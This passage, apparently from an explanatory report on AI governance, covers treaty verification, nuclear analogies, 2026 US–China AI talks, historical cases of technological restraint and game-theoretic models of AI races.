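Governments could start using the three human layers quickly. A large project would be hard to keep secret, since OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could use a small, loyal and closely watched team to avoid leaks, and it will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the work.

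Inspection also creates a risk of theft, because inspectors with access to a model's weights could copy them. Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded computing cluster for the tests. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, and the inspected side would control the building's exits and outside connections. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building.

These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months could do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in the draft treaty. The treaty's enforcers would therefore need to catch much smaller projects. Scher and colleagues want inspectors inside the data centres until better tools exist, because owners could probably evade today's remote monitoring.

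Baker and colleagues also doubt that any agreement could keep a capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to prepare defences before the newest capabilities spread. That purpose suits pacing AI development better than halting it for decades.

### What can nuclear arms control teach?

Proposals modelled on nuclear controls usually treat chips, rather than model weights, as the counterpart of uranium. This is because inspectors can weigh uranium and a state that exports some has less left, whereas a state that sends a model's weights abroad still has the model.

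The comparison is still imperfect, because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but no similar measurement separates civilian AI from dangerous AI. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons normally use about 90%. In AI, the same chips can run a customer service chatbot or train a frontier model, and the same model can help both defenders and attackers.

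In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists further differences that critics raise, including private companies' large role in AI and disagreement about how dangerous it is. But she argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

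Nuclear history shows that bitter rivals will accept intrusive inspections. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They told each other where their weapons were, shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. An earlier treaty on medium-range missiles let inspectors stay outside former missile factories for thirteen years to weigh large vehicles leaving the sites and sometimes x-ray them. The International Atomic Energy Agency now has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide.

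Most of these inspections looked for large objects or tracked known materials. An inspector at the gate of a data centre could learn something from its power use, but could not tell what its chips were computing. Arms control could also tolerate small errors, because a few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance of power when each side had thousands. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single hidden AI project could be a disaster.

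Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites a study concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970, became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

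The draft AI treaty could face the same objection as the Baruch Plan. It would ban research into better AI chips, where China trails, so Chinese leaders might see the treaty as a way to keep China behind. American leaders might object that it gives up the American lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues concede.

Treaties that come into force may not last. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it.

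### Threats and reassurance

Some strategists think rivals could hold each other back without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, a state would not try to gain dominance through superintelligence because it would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres.

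This needs no treaty or inspectors, but each side would still have to know how close the other was to superintelligence. Such progress is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it is gradual and looks much like ordinary AI development. A government could mistake a commercial data centre for a bid for dominance and start a war. It could also act too late, since destroying a data centre achieves little once the developer has copied the trained model's weights elsewhere.

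Sabotage may also only delay a program. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) looks for ways to make such attacks less likely. "Restraint" here means that the United States would keep building powerful AI but try to convince its rivals that it would never use that AI to threaten their survival. It could make public pledges, for example, or train its models to respect other countries' sovereignty.

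They see two main reasons rivals might not believe this. A penalty that would deter the United States today might look trivial once AI had made the country far more powerful, so an aggressive government could pretend to be peaceful until then. American leaders also change, and a sincere promise from one president may mean little to the next. Some measures could make an attack difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted one, but the strongest depend on technology that does not exist.

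Patell and Guest think reassurance is more promising if rivals are unsure whether AI can give any country such dominance. The United States would then only have to make them feel safe enough not to attack. Reassurance could reduce the risk of war, but it would not slow anyone's AI development.

### What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 President Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments.

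When they met again in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House put both commitments in writing but gave no start date for the channel. It also did not define which incidents the channel would cover or what the two sides would tell each other, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

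For a US-China channel on AI incidents to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent accidents.

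Trump said the talks would not slow American development. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China by at least a year. Most published estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models are shorter than that. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results in September might be nearly all that the two countries' relations would allow.

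In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing test methods could help both countries find dangers earlier, but it would not require either country to run the tests or hold back a model that failed.

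Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a broader and vaguer account. It quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

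No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described, according to another VOA report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither has said what counts as a major operation or how much a human must do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds might satisfy Bessent's wording.

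On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a wider agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

None of these initiatives legally requires a government to limit the models its companies train or to admit foreign inspectors. The incident channel is a political commitment with unsettled details, the Shenzhen understanding is based on officials' accounts of what the leaders agreed, and the Manchester Compact is still a proposal. The compact's independent checks could go further than anything the United States and China have announced together, but only if governments agree on who conducts them and what happens to a country that refuses.

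## Have promising technologies been held back before?

Vinge argued that a technology's advantages make forbidding it pointless. If he was right, there should be few technologies that people wanted and could have built but gave up. Maas's 2022 survey on the legal website Verfassungsblog describes more than a dozen such cases, and his longer working list has about 160, although he says many of those still need analysis.

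### Technologies that states abandoned

In some of Maas's cases, nobody decided to hold anything back. Weavers worked for five thousand years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. In England, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. These delays are weak evidence about whether people can hold back a technology they know they could have.

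The deliberate decisions are more useful:

- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", weapons meant to spread radioactive material.
- Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era.
- The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.
- A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.
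- In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. Governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But the governments that abandoned their programmes gave up a weapon that the United States already had, and some did so under American pressure or protection. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that states can limit a weapon's spread than that they can stop the first one from being built.

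Maas thinks lists like his undercount restraint, because people remember the weapons that appeared and the arms control that failed, while weapons nobody built get little mention and may leave no record. He is probably right, but his list still can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it doesn't count the times when someone feared a technology and built it anyway.

### Did these technologies simply not work?

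One objection is that people gave up many of these technologies because they were useless or too expensive. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and cost too much. Maas says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries explain this at least as well. If most of the examples are like these, they show only that people don't build things they don't want.

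Maas accepts that this explains some cases, but says hindsight makes it seem to explain nearly all of them, because once a state has dropped a technology, people assume it never could have worked. In other cases the cause was political instability, quarrels between institutions or diplomatic bargaining. In a few, governments seem to have acted out of real concern about risks, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure.

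His reply shows that technologies are sometimes stopped for reasons other than failing to work. But "a few" is not many, and nobody can count on ministries to disagree at the right time.

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases that avoid the objection. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would have fallen on other people. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three:

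- *Geoengineering.* Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it.
- *Nuclear power.* Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- *Human challenge trials.* Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

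These technologies were clearly valuable to society, but Korzekwa mainly doubts whether any one person or company could have profited from them. A cooler planet benefits everybody, for example, so no company gives up large profits by not pursuing geoengineering. He expects AI developers to profit from their technology more easily, which makes these cases weaker evidence about AI.

Geoengineering also shows how much a norm among scientists can depend on a few respected people. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

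### How a norm spreads between countries

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a three-stage "life cycle" of norms. In the first stage, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. Henri Dunant, a Swiss banker, did this after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross, and his campaign led to the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and the wounded in war.

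If enough states agree, others adopt the norm in a cascade, because they feel pressure to conform, want to look legitimate or care what their peers think of them. In the last stage people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as with women's right to vote.

A norm rarely starts to spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted it. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty countries supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December.

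Finnemore and Sikkink can't say why the tipping point falls where it does, and they note that many norms never reach it. It also matters which states sign up, because some are "critical", meaning that their refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. France and Britain both made landmines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none. The landmine norm spread without the United States, but a norm against building some kind of AI would restrain very little if either the United States or China refused, even if a hundred other countries supported it.

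States can also abandon a norm. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic countries have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

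Within two years a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species into what is called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

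About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They disagreed sharply about how dangerous the work was, and they had stopped the experiments that could have shown who was right. On the third evening a panel of lawyers talked to them about negligence, lawsuits and the government agencies that might take over, which made them more eager to agree on their own rules. The next day they voted to resume work under safeguards that varied with the estimated danger. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for the moratorium.

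At first the only penalty for breaking the moratorium was the disapproval of colleagues. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Scientists who ignored the rules could then lose their grants.

The rules stayed strict until the end of 1978, by which time scientists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

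Asilomar only slowed research. The complete halt lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and nearly everyone involved wanted the research to continue. Berg doubted that the same approach would settle later disputes. In 1974 the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had organised against them, and the argument was mainly about safety. Later controversies also involved commercial interests and moral or religious disagreements that no technical meeting could resolve. AI researchers have since met at Asilomar and named their own principles after it, but their industry has far more money at stake than molecular biology had in 1975.

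### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) attributes this partly to a taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first would be wrong.

Few people expected such a taboo. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombings. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people "could lay their hands upon them". The Eisenhower administration tried to get nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons for limited use.

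Tannenwald finds four ways in which the taboo grew:

- *Public pressure.* Protest movements and countries without nuclear weapons campaigned against them, often through the United Nations.
- *Rivalry.* The Soviet Union kept proposing a ban, partly to discredit weapons in which the United States was ahead. About 500 million people signed a 1950 petition that was part of this effort.
- *Individual leaders.* President Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after the attack on Nagasaki. In 1946 he put the weapons in civilian hands, and he recoiled from using them in Korea.
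- *Habit.* Each year without nuclear war made people expect the next to be the same.

The United States, the strongest military power, opposed a ban for decades to keep the option of using its weapons. The taboo is therefore evidence against the idea that only powerful states can create a norm about weapons.

No nuclear-armed state has accepted a legal ban on using its weapons. A leader who used one would face international outrage and possibly retaliation, and it is hard to tell which matters more. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) argues that fear of retaliation explains at best part of leaders' restraint, since they also held back when they had no retaliation to fear.

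But the public may care less about the nuclear taboo than this suggests. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use mostly by whether it would be militarily effective. Tannenwald's evidence comes largely from leaders and institutions, so both findings could be true. If they are, the taboo depends on a fairly small number of officials who accept it, and a president who broke it might not face much anger at home.

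The taboo also leaves states free to build nuclear weapons and prepare to use them. Its closest counterpart in AI would be a norm about use, such as the one Biden and Xi stated, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The taboo gives much less reason to hope that a norm could stop states from building powerful AI.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of a human embryo in a way that the child can pass on. Scientists have long agreed that it is too dangerous to use for pregnancies, and 70 countries prohibit it, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026).

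In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He said he had used CRISPR, a common gene-editing tool, to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because CRISPR can cause large accidental changes to an embryo's DNA. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and he has since been released.

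The norm did not stop him, and his colleagues abroad could condemn the experiment only after the children were born. He needed an ordinary laboratory and some willing couples, neither of which is easy to monitor. But he won no acclaim and went to prison, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. A norm like this can keep a practice rare but can't guarantee that nobody will try it. That is useful if each violation harms a few people and much less useful if a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

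Better technology is now putting pressure on the norm. A newer method called base editing changes one letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Two recent studies on donated embryos found that it made major chromosome damage less likely, although some embryos had the edit in only some of their cells and others had unintended changes elsewhere. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing was "a non-starter", but that the new work had restored the possibility.

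Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that three start-ups were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March after its founders fell out. Cathy Tie, one of the founders, then started Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

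Scientists who oppose embryo editing only because it is unsafe will have less reason to object as it gets safer. Other opponents have objections that don't depend on safety. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, fears that treatment will slide into enhancement and that rich parents will buy advantages for their children. The norm's future depends on how many people share her objections and on how much money companies can make before the dispute over them is settled.

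### Mirror life

A more recent norm concerns mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet. The proteins in known living things consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, and their DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror organism would have the reverse of both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise molecules by their shape. Few natural predators could digest mirror bacteria either, so the bacteria might spread widely and be impossible to recall.

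The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Some of them had been trying to build mirror cells themselves. Enforcement of their recommendations depends almost entirely on the opinion of colleagues and the decisions of funders, so they are at the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model of how norms develop.

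The effort to prevent mirror bacteria still has several advantages. The scientists thought these bacteria were at least ten years away, so no company and few careers depended on them. The proposed boundary is also clear. The scientists objected to creating a living mirror organism that can reproduce, but they did not ask anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

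It is too early to say whether the norm will hold. Researchers give up little by stopping now, but it will be harder to stop if someone gets close to making a mirror cell and has a profitable use for it.

### Two cases that went the other way

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing or producing biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in laboratories that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

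The convention had no inspectors, unlike the later nuclear treaties. The norm against biological weapons led Soviet leaders to hide their programme but not to end it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. America's decision to give up these weapons, which had encouraged Joy, may still have been wise, but the Soviet Union did not follow, partly because it did not believe the Americans had given them up.

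In the other case, a warning led to the opposite of restraint. The physicist Leo Szilard realised early that splitting atoms might make a bomb possible, and tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. A French team refused and published its results in the spring of 1939. Hatz cites a study that found Szilard's efforts to keep results secret and his warnings to officials had limited or ambiguous success at best.

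That August, Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. It warned that uranium could be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. The American project stayed small for two years, until British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical, and it eventually became the Manhattan Project. After the war it emerged that Germany had never come close to building a bomb.

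Szilard and Einstein could not warn Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb without also telling him what the United States might gain by building one first. Roosevelt had no way to check what Germany was doing, so the warning gave him a reason to start a programme. People who tell governments that AI could decide which country dominates the world risk giving them a similar reason to develop it.

### Which conditions does AI share?

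AI has two of the features that made restraint easier in the past. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, and they need enormous numbers of expensive chips. In these respects, frontier AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like gene editing, which one scientist could do in an ordinary laboratory. Barnett's plan relies on both features.

Past cases of restraint apply mainly to the first developer of a given capability. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can prevent copying. The lag between closed and open-weight models fits this argument, as does the American government's experience with encryption. If so, restraint is most likely to work before anyone has built the dangerous model.

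The conditions missing for AI are harder to make up for. Maas finds that states have more often given up a technology on their own when it would take a long time to develop, might never prove useful and would earn nothing in the meantime. Mirror bacteria fit that description well, but AI companies sell each new model while they work on the next, so every step towards a more dangerous system can earn back its cost. Stopping has also been easier when one institution controlled the work, as DARPA did with its thinking machines, but no single institution could cancel AI development today.

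AI has no obvious line that everyone would notice someone crossing. A nuclear explosion or the birth of a child from an edited embryo is unmistakable. Korzekwa points out that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. A limit on training compute is an attempt to create a line, but better algorithms keep increasing what a model trained within that limit can do.

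Public aversion to AI is also weaker. Many people are uneasy about AI, but they use it at work and at home, which was never true of anthrax or atomic bombs. An executive who releases a more powerful model ahead of schedule usually gets good reviews, whereas one who broke nuclear safety rules to build a reactor would be condemned.

Restricting AI as successfully as nuclear power might not be enough, because preventing most AI development may not prevent most of the harm. Korzekwa notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a norm that prevents most of them does prevent most of the harm.

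These differences count most heavily against a general norm that nobody should build more powerful AI. A norm against a particular act, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons or publishing the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, would have a clearer boundary, and companies would give up much less by following it.

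## How could shared awareness change what rivals choose?

Vinge's argument that nobody can control AI depends on the assumption that no actor will hold back unless all do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, helps show when rivals are stuck in a race and when shared awareness of a danger could get them out.

### A race with no shared danger

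Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The payoffs stand for everything a developer wants, such as profit, influence and security.

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, when both would have got 3 by holding. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold doesn't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

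People in the AI industry often describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that employees who signed a letter in July 2026 thought competition was too intense for any laboratory to slow down alone. But a developer can have good reason not to slow down alone without being in a prisoner's dilemma. It is in one only if it would still race when it was certain that all its rivals had stopped.

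### What changes when both accept the danger

Now suppose both developers believe that racing by either of them could cause a disaster that would harm both. Let *c* be each developer's expected loss if either races, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to that developer. If a disaster would do 100 units of harm to each developer and racing brings a 2% chance of one, *c* is 2.

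| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff with no danger | A's payoff with expected loss *c* | A's payoff if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold | 4 | 4 − *c* | 2 |
| Hold | Race | 0 | −*c* | −2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 − *c* | −1 |

If B holds, A now gets 3 by holding and 4 − *c* by racing, so A should hold whenever *c* is more than 1. If B races, A suffers the expected loss either way and still does better by 1 if it races too. So there are two stable outcomes, one where both hold and one where both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold if it is sure enough that the other will.

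How sure A must be that B will hold depends on *c*. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B holding. A's expected payoff is 3*q* − *c*(1 − *q*) if A holds and 3*q* + 1 − *c* if A races, so holding is better only when *q* is greater than 1/*c*. A has to be more than 80% sure of B when *c* is 1.25, more than 50% sure when *c* is 2, and more than 10% sure when *c* is 10.

A fairly small change in beliefs can change which game developers are in. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, developers who put its chance at 0.5% are in a prisoner's dilemma, and developers who put it at 2% are in an assurance game. The second group may still race, because even a developer that is aware of the danger gains from holding back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

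Both rivals have to accept the danger. If B thinks *c* is only 0.5, B will race whatever A does, and if A knows this, A will race too, however frightened it is. A's doubts about what B believes can have the same effect. Suppose *c* is 2 and A thinks there is a 60% chance that B accepts the danger. A also thinks that B, if it does accept the danger, is 80% likely to hold, since B might still race because it doubts A. The overall chance that B holds is then 48%, and A races. Common knowledge matters here because A would hold if it could get rid of either doubt.

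### How inspection reduces the need for trust

A needs less trust in B if it would find out in time that B was racing. Suppose inspectors or spies have a probability *p* of catching a secret race early enough for the other developer to join on equal terms. Each developer can then plan to hold unless it catches the other racing. Under this plan, A should hold if *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(*c* + 2*p*). If *c* is 2, A has to be more than 50% sure that B will hold when no secret races would be caught in time, but only about 17% sure when half would be.

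Inspection can also make up for a lack of fear. If *c* is 0.5, A would get 3.5 by racing against a developer that holds, compared with 3 by holding too. With a 50% chance of being caught, A would expect only 2 from a secret race, so it should hold if B does. The verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe could therefore help rival governments reach an agreement even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

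The calculation assumes that A can catch up once it discovers the cheating. If B already has a lead that nobody can close, A gains little by finding out.

### Would a greater danger stop the race?

In the table, the expected loss does not affect A's choice when B races, because A suffers it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on this point. It models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect any player's decision. Making the catastrophe worse only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which rational players deploy their systems although they expect to end up worse off. In the example above, two developers who distrust each other are in this position when *c* is 2, because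 both race and each expects −1.

This argument is right about rivals who are convinced that the other side will race whatever they do, but it is less convincing for rivals who are unsure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for the states involved that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If so, A can't treat B's choice as fixed, and one disadvantage of racing is that it makes B less likely to hold back.

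*Strategic Preemption* instead suggests making developers liable for the danger they create. If a developer in the example had to pay a penalty of more than 1 for racing and nothing for holding, racing would be worse than holding whatever the other developer did, so neither would need to trust the other. A government could impose such a penalty on companies, but it would have to collect the money before a catastrophe, since no company could pay for one afterwards. There is no government above the United States and China to impose a penalty on them.

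The table assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. But if both would cut back on safety tests to stay ahead, A could reduce the danger by holding. If a second racer would add more than 1 to A's expected loss, A should hold even if B is certain to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both pause if they think it would be bad enough, and both race if they fear it too little. In between, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races. In another, lopsided case, the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the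 weaker one races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, which is a concern if the gap between the United States and China is only a few months. A weaker fear of catastrophe is enough to make a moratorium worthwhile if winning would bring less of an advantage, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Two of the seven researchers behind the model work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The model shows that a moratorium could be in a state's interest, but it can't show whether today's leaders fear a catastrophe enough to choose one.

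Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for companies that care only about profit. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk generally grows as the gap widens. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

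When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When it is high, the firms no longer race forever. In this model, a firm that is clearly ahead controls the danger by itself, so if the risk is great enough, it does better to wait for safety research to catch up. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both favour pacing. But even when safety research is very fast, two firms may still race if each expects the other to.

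### One mistake among many developers

So far there have been only two developers. Suppose instead that 20 developers could build a dangerous model, any one of them could expose everyone to the loss, and each of A's 19 rivals is 95% likely to hold. The chance that all 19 hold is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so A should hold only if *c* is more than about 2.65. With a single rival who is 95% likely to hold, *c* would need to be only a little over 1.

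Developers can race without being greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of well-meaning people will take harmful actions too often if any one of them can act alone. Each person's estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm contains some error, and the person with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens.

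If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If each person has a 5% chance of error, this is 14% for three people and 64% for 20. Reducing each person's chance of error to 1% would lower the figure for 20 people to 18%. This is one reason limits on proliferation can be useful even if everyone who gets a capability means well.

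One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done this before him but hadn't. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became one of the country's worst pests. Publishing a model's weights is similar, since one developer can do it against the judgment of all the others.

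The 64% figure holds only if the errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments were identical, the chance that anyone acted would be only 5%, but if one acted, all 20 would. The figure for a real industry is probably between 5% and 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to counter the curse:

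- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
- Each person can allow for the fact that they would be the one to act only if they were more optimistic than everyone else. In one version of their model, a person who would act alone on any positive estimate should demand a clearly higher one when four people could act.
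- People can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, for example by following existing laws and customs or holding a majority vote.

A vote is very effective if the voters' errors are independent. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of making a mistake, the chance that more than half of them make it is less than one in a billion. In the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, scientists agreed to let the group decide. But a vote binds only those who accept its result, so a developer determined to publish could ignore it.

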